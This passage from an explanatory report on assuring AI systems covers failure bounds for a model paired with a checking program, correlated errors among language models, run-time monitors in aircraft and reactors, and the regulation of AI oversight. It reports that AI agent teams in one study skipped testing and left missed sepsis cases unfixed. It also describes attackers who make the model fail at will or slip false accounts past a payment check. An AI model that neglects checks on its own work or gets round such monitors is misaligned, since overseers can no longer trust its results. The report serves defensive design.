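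In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) compare this to drawing a ball from each of two urns. One urn holds all possible demands, and the black balls are those on which A fails. The other holds the programs that B's developers might have produced, and the black balls are the unsatisfactory ones. A draw from one urn doesn't affect a draw from the other. If both channels were described by failure rates, there would be only one urn, because the same demand determines whether each channel fails.

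In the payment example, a demand is an invoice that asks for money to go to an unregistered account. Channel A is the model, which should decline to propose the payment, and channel B is the checking program. Suppose that the model fails on one such invoice in 1,000 (pA = 10^−3), and that there is a 1% chance that the program has any fault that would let such a payment through (pB = 10^−2). The bound is then:

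10^−3 × 10^−2 = 10^−5, or one in 100,000

Imagine 100 companies in this position. At 99 of them the program is perfect, and no money goes out. At the other, it lets through everything the model proposes, which is one such invoice in 1,000. The average across all 100 is one in 100,000.

In the theorem, the clerk can be channel A and the program channel B. The clerk cannot be channel B, because no one could plausibly claim that a clerk will never miss a bad payment. For a clerk and a model, or for two clerks, the company would need to know the covariance.

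### Doubt about the numbers

The theorem treats pA and pB as known, but people have to estimate them, and their doubts about the two may be linked. For example, if the model fails in testing, assessors may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, and may then be less sure of the program too.

Suppose there is an even chance that the developers understood the requirements well, in which case pA is 0.0002 and pB is 0.002. Otherwise, pA is 0.0018 and pB is 0.018. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is 0.0000164, which is 64% higher than the product of the averages.

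Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding C, the probability of a problem common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a faulty shared part. They assume that the system is certain to fail if there is such a problem:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

UK guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends claiming no less than 10^−5 for common-cause faults. With that value for C, the bound in the example doubles to about 2 × 10^−5, or one in 50,000. If better evidence reduced pA and pB to 10^−4 each, their product would be 10^−8, but the total would still be just over 10^−5. Beyond a certain point, therefore, effort is better spent on finding shared causes than on improving either channel.

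The estimate of pB also needs support. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values between 10^−2 and 10^−4 are credible for thoroughly analysed software, but acknowledge that nobody has much experience in assessing such probabilities. A formal proof is good evidence but doesn't make pB zero, because the specification may be wrong. If a test during the final assessment reveals a failure in B, the developers can no longer claim that B is perfect and have to replace it.

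In 2013, Littlewood and Povyakalo published another way to handle linked doubts, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that pA is below 10^−3 and 90% confident that pB is below 10^−2, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10^−5. This holds however the doubts are linked, because the chance that at least one statement is wrong can't exceed 5% plus 10%.

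Zhao and colleagues addressed a different difficulty. Clean tests can't distinguish a perfect program from one with an extremely low failure rate. In their earlier work, the most pessimistic analysis gave no increase in confidence that a program was perfect, even after infinitely many clean tests. They therefore replaced "perfect" with "quasi-perfect", meaning that the failure probability is below some tiny limit, ε. For a reactor that needs its protection system about twice a year for 50 years, a limit of 10^−4 gives a 99% chance of no failure in its lifetime. If pB is now the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

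ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

With ε = 10^−6 and the earlier values for pA and pB, the bound is about 1.1 × 10^−5. This is slightly higher than before, but tests can support it better.

### When an attacker controls channel A

Littlewood and Rushby assume that demands arise at random, whereas an attacker chooses them. If an attacker can make the model fail at will, pA is 1, and their formula implies a bound of pB instead of pA × pB, although their paper does not include this result. In the payment example, the bound rises from one in 100,000 to one in 100, before adding anything for common causes.

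A better model doesn't lower the bound against such an attacker. To lower it, the company has to simplify the program or obtain stronger evidence that it is correct, such as a machine-checked proof. If the company has tested the model on representative cases, it can still use the figure of one in 100,000 for honest mistakes, but it should state the two claims separately.

However, this bound does not grow with the number of attacks, which is the main advantage of a check that could plausibly be perfect over one that is merely reliable. A perfect program blocks every bad payment, so if there is a 1% chance that the program is imperfect, the chance that any attack gets past it is at most 1%, even after a million attempts. If a reviewer instead has an independent 1% chance of missing each bad request, the chance that at least one of 1,000 bad requests gets through is more than 99.99%.

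Quasi-perfection doesn't provide the same protection, because an attacker will search for the rare invoice on which the program fails and then send it repeatedly. A failure rate of one in a million matters little when invoices arrive at random, but it offers little protection once an attacker has found an invoice that causes a failure.

### Shared data and shared authors

Checks that otherwise have nothing in common can still share a cause of failure. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. The fault was in software that filtered data from sensors measuring the angle of the airflow, and that software had no separately designed backup. They warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse design. A driverless car has the same weakness if its safety system relies on the main system's picture of the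 road.

The payment assistant's checks share a source, the vendor register. If a thief persuades an employee to enter a false account in it, the checking program will find a match, and so will a clerk who looks up the supplier there. Phoning the supplier on a number from an old contract would be a more independent check than having a second clerk consult the register.

Having a model draft the rules meant to control it creates another common cause of failure, just as one misreading can spoil both a program and its tests when a model writes both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when the same kind of AI model builds, defends and tests software, failures at the three stages correlate, and no stage is well placed to find some of the defects. If a model has drafted its own rules, a value of 10^−5 for C would be far too optimistic unless someone else had checked them.

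Using a different model for each job helps, but not enough to make the models' failures independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Campos, 2026) compared programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed on the same tests far more often than independence predicts. Majority votes among three or five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.

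### How often different models make the same mistakes

An AI reviewer is a useful second check only if it catches what the first model gets wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would have agreed 33% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

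That second pattern makes it harder to get independence by buying from another supplier. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel of AI judges is worth. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is:

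k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if the judges had been independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

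The judges were wrong about 32% of the time on average. At that rate, a correlation of 0.391 means that when one judge is wrong, a second is also wrong about 59% of the time. If the same correlation applied to two checks that each fail once in 1,000 cases, both would fail in about four cases in 10,000, so the second check would catch only about 60% of the first one's misses. Nobody has shown that the correlation is the same for such rare errors, but the calculation illustrates how much a moderate correlation can weaken a second check.

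Other tasks show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people.

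Choosing models for their differences helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models construct their answers to ordinary chat prompts, and used this to select groups of five. When models voted on test questions, the selected groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 given by other groups of similar ability.

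*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and found that redundancy can still be worthwhile. Of the 48 accepted programs, 27 never failed in a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same circle.

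Ron and colleagues then tried majority voting in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. Voting eliminates one program's odd mistakes but not the mistakes that most of the group share. Among the groups that failed at all, the average was about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419.

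Most of these studies used exam questions or programming exercises, so their figures don't show how often two models would miss the same fraudulent invoice. A company can measure that by testing the reviewing model on bad payments that the first model has proposed. If the reviewer catches 95% of bad payments in general but only 40% of the ones the first model proposed, the company can base its security claim only on the 40% figure.

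### Agents that review one another

A reviewing agent may also notice a problem and leave it for someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both with the data provided, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

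Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from the team's results on another task.

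Srinivasan and colleagues tried three kinds of review: separate reviewers checked the work, the programmers checked one another's work, or the manager checked it. They tested each kind with ordinary instructions and with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six versions reliably closed the gap.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing sepsis cases, or to fix the problem once they found it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Accounting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. Diffusion of responsibility probably also explains why review had so little effect. A reviewer could request changes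 to one programmer's part, but no agent was responsible for the whole result.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and one programmer became safety lead, with authority to change any file. Together, these changes raised the sepsis score by 32 points over the ordinary team. The lead helped mainly by restoring the testing and fixing that teams had neglected, while the specification seems to have made the agents' decisions more cautious.

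The evidence for this explanation is weaker outside the sepsis task. In the recommender task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the agents were Claude models, as was the model that labelled their behaviour from the transcripts. The study measured how agents traded safety against cost, not whether they caught an attack.

Even so, a company that adds a reviewing agent to its payment assistant has good reason to make that agent responsible for the final payment and let it stop the transfer, rather than only comment. The agent would still be a guardrail, so the claim about unregistered accounts should still rest on the checking program.

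## What do nuclear plants, aircraft and driverless cars show?

Nuclear and aviation engineers put simple checks around complicated controllers long before AI agents existed. The approach also works for some AI-flown aircraft. It works much less well for driverless cars, because a car's check may itself need AI to see the road.

### Three systems in a nuclear plant

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a nuclear power station usually has three systems. The control system runs the plant efficiently and safely. If the plant starts to drift, the limitation system brings it back within a safe range without stopping power production. If a safety measurement still crosses its limit, the shutdown system stops the reactor.

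Engineers build the control, limitation and shutdown systems carefully, but the safety claim rests only on the shutdown system. It is the easiest to specify and verify because it compares measurements with fixed limits and shuts the reactor down if any measurement exceeds its limit. The control and limitation systems are more complicated and harder to verify because they have to keep the plant running as well as safe. Sizewell B, the station associated with the two-channel theorem, has two shutdown systems.

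The limitation system is still worth having because an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive. Suppose the plant drifts out of range 20 times a year and the limitation system corrects it 19 times. The shutdown system then faces one demand a year instead of 20. This doesn't affect a claim that shutdown fails on at most one demand in 10,000. But a claim about accidents per year also depends on how many demands there are, so the engineers have to justify that number too.

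An operator could add an AI controller to such a plant without changing the basis of the safety claim. Winther and Fredriksen suggest keeping the old control software and adding a monitor that selects either that software or the AI on every cycle. The monitor checks the plant's state rather than the AI's commands, so the AI can issue unusual commands while the plant stays within bounds. The AI can also keep learning in service, because the safety argument doesn't depend on what it has learned. If the monitor makes the wrong selection, the plant may shut down unnecessarily, but the shutdown system still protects it.

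Stopping a reactor may not be enough to make it safe. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the plant then lost the power it needed to cool them. If a safe state depends on continuing work, such as cooling, that work needs its own protection.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

In aviation, this approach is called run-time assurance. A monitor tracks the aircraft while an unproven controller flies it, and switches control to a simpler, verified backup before the aircraft breaks a limit. The main standard is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to showing in advance that a complex function is correct. The protective components must still meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires.

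Engineers can choose what the monitor watches. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) lists four options: the AI's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs and the state of the aircraft. Engineers can use the inputs or internal activity only if they know which patterns go with poor performance, but they can check whether the aircraft is still on the runway without knowing anything about the AI.

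The AI-controlled drone that has to stay in its permitted airspace is a simple case, because conventional systems can detect when it nears the boundary, or geofence, and turn it back. The difficulty is deciding when to turn. The radius of a level turn is:

R = V² / (g × tan φ)

Here V is the speed, φ is the bank angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A small fixed-wing drone flying at 20 metres per second and banking at 45 degrees needs about 41 metres. A jet flying at 200 metres per second and banking at 60 degrees needs about 2,400 metres, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. The monitor therefore has to act well before the aircraft reaches the fence, and earlier still at higher speeds.

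### Flight tests on the X-62A

The US Air Force tests experimental flight software on the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 fighter. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes Guardrails, a run-time assurance system that the team tested on the X-62A in September 2024. Despite the name, it is conventional control software and does not rely on an AI model's judgement.

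The software repeatedly predicts what would happen if its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, began immediately. From this it calculates h, the smallest safety margin along the predicted path, which also takes into account whether the aircraft would complete the turn. It then blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ = e^(−βh)

The engineers choose the constant β, which determines how early the backup starts taking over. When the margin is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. When βh falls to 0.7, the backup has about half the control, and when the margin reaches zero, it has all of it. The pilot therefore feels a gradual change instead of a sudden takeover.

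The tests covered 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot tried to break the limits, which were an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a geofence, and a range of 0.2 to 4 g for the force on the pilot. The altitude and geofence limits held throughout. The force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the software used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands.

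The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. No limit covered this, so it is comparable to in-policy harm in an AI-assisted system. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and its angle to the airflow.

The limits don't depend on who gives the commands, so a hostile human pilot can reasonably test them. But these flights can't show how often an AI pilot would trigger the system. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a neural network flying with a similar safety filter, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

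AI agents have flown the real X-62A with an older form of protection. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, called the AI agents "completely unproven" but said no test was riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

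The team could change the AI quickly because the protection didn't depend on it. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. In the programme's 2023 dogfights, the AI-controlled aircraft came within 2,000 feet of an F-16 flown by a human.

Kohler also reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. The monitor's safety trips work automatically and separately from the pilots' switch, so this doesn't show how often the monitor intervened. Neither Kohler nor Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that number. According to the magazine, the developers added rules against overstressing the airframe before the live flights, which may have reduced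 interventions.

The flights have continued, and in April 2026 AI agents used an infrared sensor to intercept other aircraft 27 times over eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). A parallel programme tested improved rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits that users set, but *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) gives no intervention figures.

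### How often a monitor steps in

*Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of a learned flight controller with a rule-based shield, reports how often the shield intervened. Over 180 missions with one version of the controller, the shield made the controller back off an average of 0.87 times per mission and nudged it 2.05 times, and the total was about 6.7 interventions per mission including stalls and holds. On one of the missions, the controller succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts without the shield and about 20 of 36 with it.

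The shield clearly helped, but it had to intervene often. A high intervention rate makes the shield's reliability more important, since each intervention is another occasion on which it could fail. A rise in the rate after an update is also a useful warning that the controller or its surroundings have changed, even if there have been no accidents.

Overriding a learned controller can also cause missions to fail. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studied a supervisor that takes over from a learned drone controller to avoid collisions. In one set of tests, the interruptions made an ordinary learned controller fail about 47% of the missions it would otherwise have completed. Controllers designed to cope with interruptions failed between 24% and 38% of theirs. The manoeuvre may avoid a collision but leave the drone somewhere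 the controller can't easily continue from, so engineers also have to test how the controller performs when it regains control.

### When the check needs AI to see

A drone can measure its own position without AI, but a driverless car has to locate the people and vehicles around it, and conventional software can form only a crude picture of a busy street. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore divide a driverless car's software into perception, which builds a picture of the surroundings, and action, which decides what to do. A conventional program can check the planned manoeuvres, but it can't protect anyone the perception software has missed, like the pedestrian in the earlier example.

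On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. The car's sensors had detected her several seconds earlier, but its software kept changing its mind about what she was. Bloomfield and Rushby list the classifications, taken from the official accident investigation:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar |
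| 5.2 | Other | Lidar |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Lidar |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Lidar |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar |

The software kept changing its classification of the woman, so it never established where she was heading. A separate program that checked the car's manoeuvres against the same classifications would not have known either.

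The delay mattered because a car needs room to stop. At 18 metres per second (about 40 miles per hour), a car travels about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds but only 22 metres in 1.2 seconds. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 23 metres to stop, even if the brakes act immediately. By the time of the last classification, a car at that speed could no longer have stopped in time.

Bloomfield and Rushby call Uber's way of combining its sensors particularly poor. They say that developers now use better methods, but that nobody knows how to assure those either.

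### Which designs engineers can assure

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways to arrange the AI and its safeguards. In this table, an "action check" is a conventional program that vets the AI's planned manoeuvres, and a "backup" is a conventional emergency system that detects its surroundings independently, without AI.

| Design | Can engineers assure it? |
|---|---|
| AI with no guard | No |
| AI with a backup | Yes |
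| AI with an action check that uses the AI's picture | No |
| AI with that action check and a backup | Yes |
| AI with an action check that uses a separate picture from a second AI | No |
| AI with an action check, both using one picture built by two different AI perception systems | Weakly |
| The same design with a backup | Yes |
| The same design with several backups for different driving conditions, and an assured detector that chooses between them | Yes |

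Every "yes" in the table depends on a backup that doesn't rely on AI for perception, and applies only to hazards the backup can detect and handle. Those may be all the hazards that a safety claim for a geofenced drone needs to cover, but they are usually a small part of what a claim for a car needs to cover.

Automatic emergency braking is the obvious backup for a car. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider strong assurance feasible for a simple radar-based system in narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But their longer report cites tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing braking systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. Braking hard can also cause a collision from behind.

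A backup that doesn't identify objects will also react to harmless ones. For example, the main AI might correctly recognise a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the emergency system detects only an obstacle and brakes hard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a second AI system between the two, which would notice the unidentified object earlier and change lanes. Like the limitation system in a nuclear plant, it would make emergency interventions rarer, but the safety claim wouldn't depend on it.

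Using several AI perception systems also helps, but some situations are hard for all of them. In one San Francisco accident, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi then dragged the person several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian being thrown under the wheels.

Another solution is to make the task simpler. A driverless shuttle bus on an isolated track doesn't need to recognise cyclists or read traffic signs, so engineers can give it a guard they can assure. The operator loses some flexibility, but the claim becomes much easier to support.

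### Waymo's record

Waymo runs driverless taxis on public roads, where it can't simplify the task that much. In November 2026, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported that the company had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This is strong evidence that the cars are in fewer injury crashes on the kinds of road they have driven. It comes from the record of the whole car, including its AI, and doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI works. Bloomfield and Rushby are right that engineers can't yet assure AI perception to aviation standards, but a company can support a more modest claim with enough driving.

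Deaths are much rarer, so the same mileage provides less evidence about them. Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate for US drivers at a little over 10 deaths per billion miles. By the 3/n rule, 270 million miles without a death would give an upper bound of about 11 per billion, close to the human rate. It would take about 3 billion miles without a death to support a claim of no more than one per billion. As with any testing, the result would apply only if the software and the roads stayed much the same.

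An average can also make problems in unusual conditions hard to see. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later, according to Fortune, the cars were still giving more than half a million weekly rides on city streets.

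An emergency brake might not have kept those cars out of the closure, because a closed road can be clear of obstacles. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a related problem by giving a vehicle faulty high-level commands, and found that checks on its immediate safety were not enough to keep it on its intended mission.

A ban on freeways is easier to enforce than a rule about construction sites, because the company can check a route against a map. It could check for closures too if highway authorities published their exact locations, but the map might not show cones that a crew put out ten minutes ago, so the car would still have to detect them.

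### Four conditions for a reliable check

The successful cases meet four conditions. Instruments can measure the boundary that the system must not cross, the check gets those measurements without relying on the AI, there is a safe state, and there is enough time to reach it. The geofenced aircraft meets all four conditions if it turns early enough. A driverless car in city traffic may have trouble meeting any of them, because the boundary involves other people's movements, the check may need AI to detect those movements, and stopping suddenly can be dangerous.

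The payment assistant meets the conditions for one claim but not for another:

| Condition | No payments to unregistered accounts | No payments for work that nobody has done |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable boundary | Yes, the account is either in the register or not | Not from the payment data alone |
| Inputs independent of the AI | Yes, the program reads the register itself | Only if someone inspects the work or an independent record confirms it |
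| Safe state | Usually, the company can hold the payment | Usually, the company can hold the payment |
| Enough time | Yes, no money moves until the check is complete | Yes, if the inspection happens before payment |

The company has an advantage over the aircraft engineers because a payment can wait, whereas a jet can't stop in mid-air. But a thief may try to get a false account into the vendor register, and the engineers' geofence tests did not include a comparable attack. The pilot in those tests attacked the limits without tampering with the navigation system.

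## What do laws, regulators and standards accept as evidence?

Laws and official guidance differ in which checks they accept. US trading rules require automatic limits. The EU AI Act's oversight article and the US test for clinical software depend on people reviewing the software's output. Illinois will require outside audits of the largest AI developers, and official guidance for industrial plants combines human review with conventional safety systems.

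### Automatic limits on trading

Brokers with access to a stock exchange often let customers, such as hedge funds, send orders electronically in the broker's name. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was concerned that some brokers did not check these orders before they reached the exchange, and that some relied only on customers' assurances that controls were in place. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second. If nobody notices for two minutes and the average order is for 300 shares at $20, the algorithm will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

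Nobody could approve those orders one at a time, so the SEC required automatic checks before each order goes out. Under Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), a broker must have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders whose price or size is out of range, and apparent duplicates. In the SEC's example, orders arrive at $6 million a second, so a $10 million limit would stop the algorithm in less than two seconds.

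The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it remains responsible for the whole system. It can't hand over the financial limits, so a customer who writes a trading algorithm can't loosen the financial limits on it.

This rule is the nearest legal equivalent to a security claim that doesn't rely on the model. It regulates access to the market, not how anyone decides what to buy, so the same limits apply to a person, a simple program and an AI agent. It still allows in-policy harm. An algorithm that keeps buying bad investments can lose money up to the limit without the controls rejecting any orders.

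The SEC estimated that brokers would initially spend about $114 million to comply, mostly on upgrading existing systems. At least once a year, a broker must also review how effective its controls are, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for that certificate. The rule is still in the federal code, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition.

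FINRA has also begun to address AI agents directly. According to *FINRA 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, FINRA wants brokers to consider monitoring what agents can access, defining when a person must be involved, logging what agents do, and restricting their actions. Unlike the pre-trade limits, these controls are not compulsory.

### Clinical software that a doctor can check

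The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the legal definition of a device covers a lot of software. In 2016 Congress excluded software for health professionals from that definition if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

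Under the first three criteria, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, must work with medical information such as patient records and published guidelines, and must support a professional's decision without replacing it. Under the fourth, it must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Software that meets all four criteria is not a device, so the professional's ability to review its advice takes the place of the regulator's review.

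The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review, and it adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. For example, it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it still oversees the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not said where "time critical" begins, so developers have to guess whether it covers a decision that a doctor must make within, say, a week.

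In one of the FDA's examples of a reviewable recommendation, a program lists treatment options for a patient with kidney failure. It names the clinical guideline it used, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and reports any information missing from the record. A doctor can then check the recommendation against the guideline without knowing how the program produced it.

A language model could also produce such a list, and the doctor could check it the same way. The agency also says that doctors benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient. This understanding is harder to provide with a language model, because the model's explanation may not describe how it produced its answer. The guideline and the patient's details are therefore better evidence for a developer to offer than the model's explanation.

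The fourth criterion depends on what the developer intends and what information it supplies. The guidance says that developers may need to test usability "in some cases", but it sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that professionals must catch. The criterion requires only that professionals be able to review the advice, which is different from catching its mistakes.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

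The EU AI Act has special requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the system must enable those people to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

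- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system, with a button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state

This list describes a supervisor who watches the system and can step in. It doesn't require each action to wait for approval, and a stop button would have come too late for PocketOS. But Article 14 also requires the oversight measures to match the system's risks and autonomy, so a regulator could argue that a fast agent needs an approval checkpoint as well as a stop button.

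The article does require a checkpoint for remote biometric identification, such as identifying a person from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act's recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justify this by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. However, the two-person rule does not apply where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which include some of the settings where a wrong match could do the most harm.

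The article requires two people to verify separately but does not require them to use different evidence, so two officers who each compare the same two blurred photographs would satisfy it. The second check adds little if the same lookalikes fool both officers.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Its requirements for most high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days before that and postponed them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules now apply from these dates:

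- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit assessment
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery

The payment assistant probably falls outside both groups, since paying suppliers is not a use of this kind. A company using a similar agent to decide who gets a loan would have to prepare for the first date.

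### AI in industrial plants

Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, for example in power stations and waterworks. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the United States, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself and can give operators false information.

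The agencies accept AI in other roles if the plant can run without it. They call for failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. They also encourage plants to send data out to the AI system instead of giving it lasting access to the control network, which applies the principle of least privilege. An AI system that only receives copies of measurements cannot directly send a command to a pump.

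CISA and its partners also want people to check the AI, but they recognise that operators who rely on it may miss dangers that it misses, and may lose the skills to run the plant by hand, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. The agencies therefore recommend training operators to compare the AI's output with evidence that has not passed through the AI, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or what they can see and hear. They also recommend that operators ask the AI to document its decisions, but this is a weaker check because the explanation comes from the AI itself.

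The guidance includes an example of a fictional plant that uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The example limits network traffic to 80% of capacity but gives no figure for false alarms, which must only be "rare" so that they don't tire the operators. A plant that followed the example would have to decide for itself how many false alarms its operators could handle.

International standards describe the conventional safety systems in more general terms. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with systems such as reactor trips and emergency brakes. It distinguishes three uses of AI:

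- AI inside a safety function
- AI that controls equipment while a safety function without AI keeps the equipment safe
- AI that helps engineers design a safety function

The second case covers designs like the reactor shutdown system and the aircraft monitors in standard F3269.

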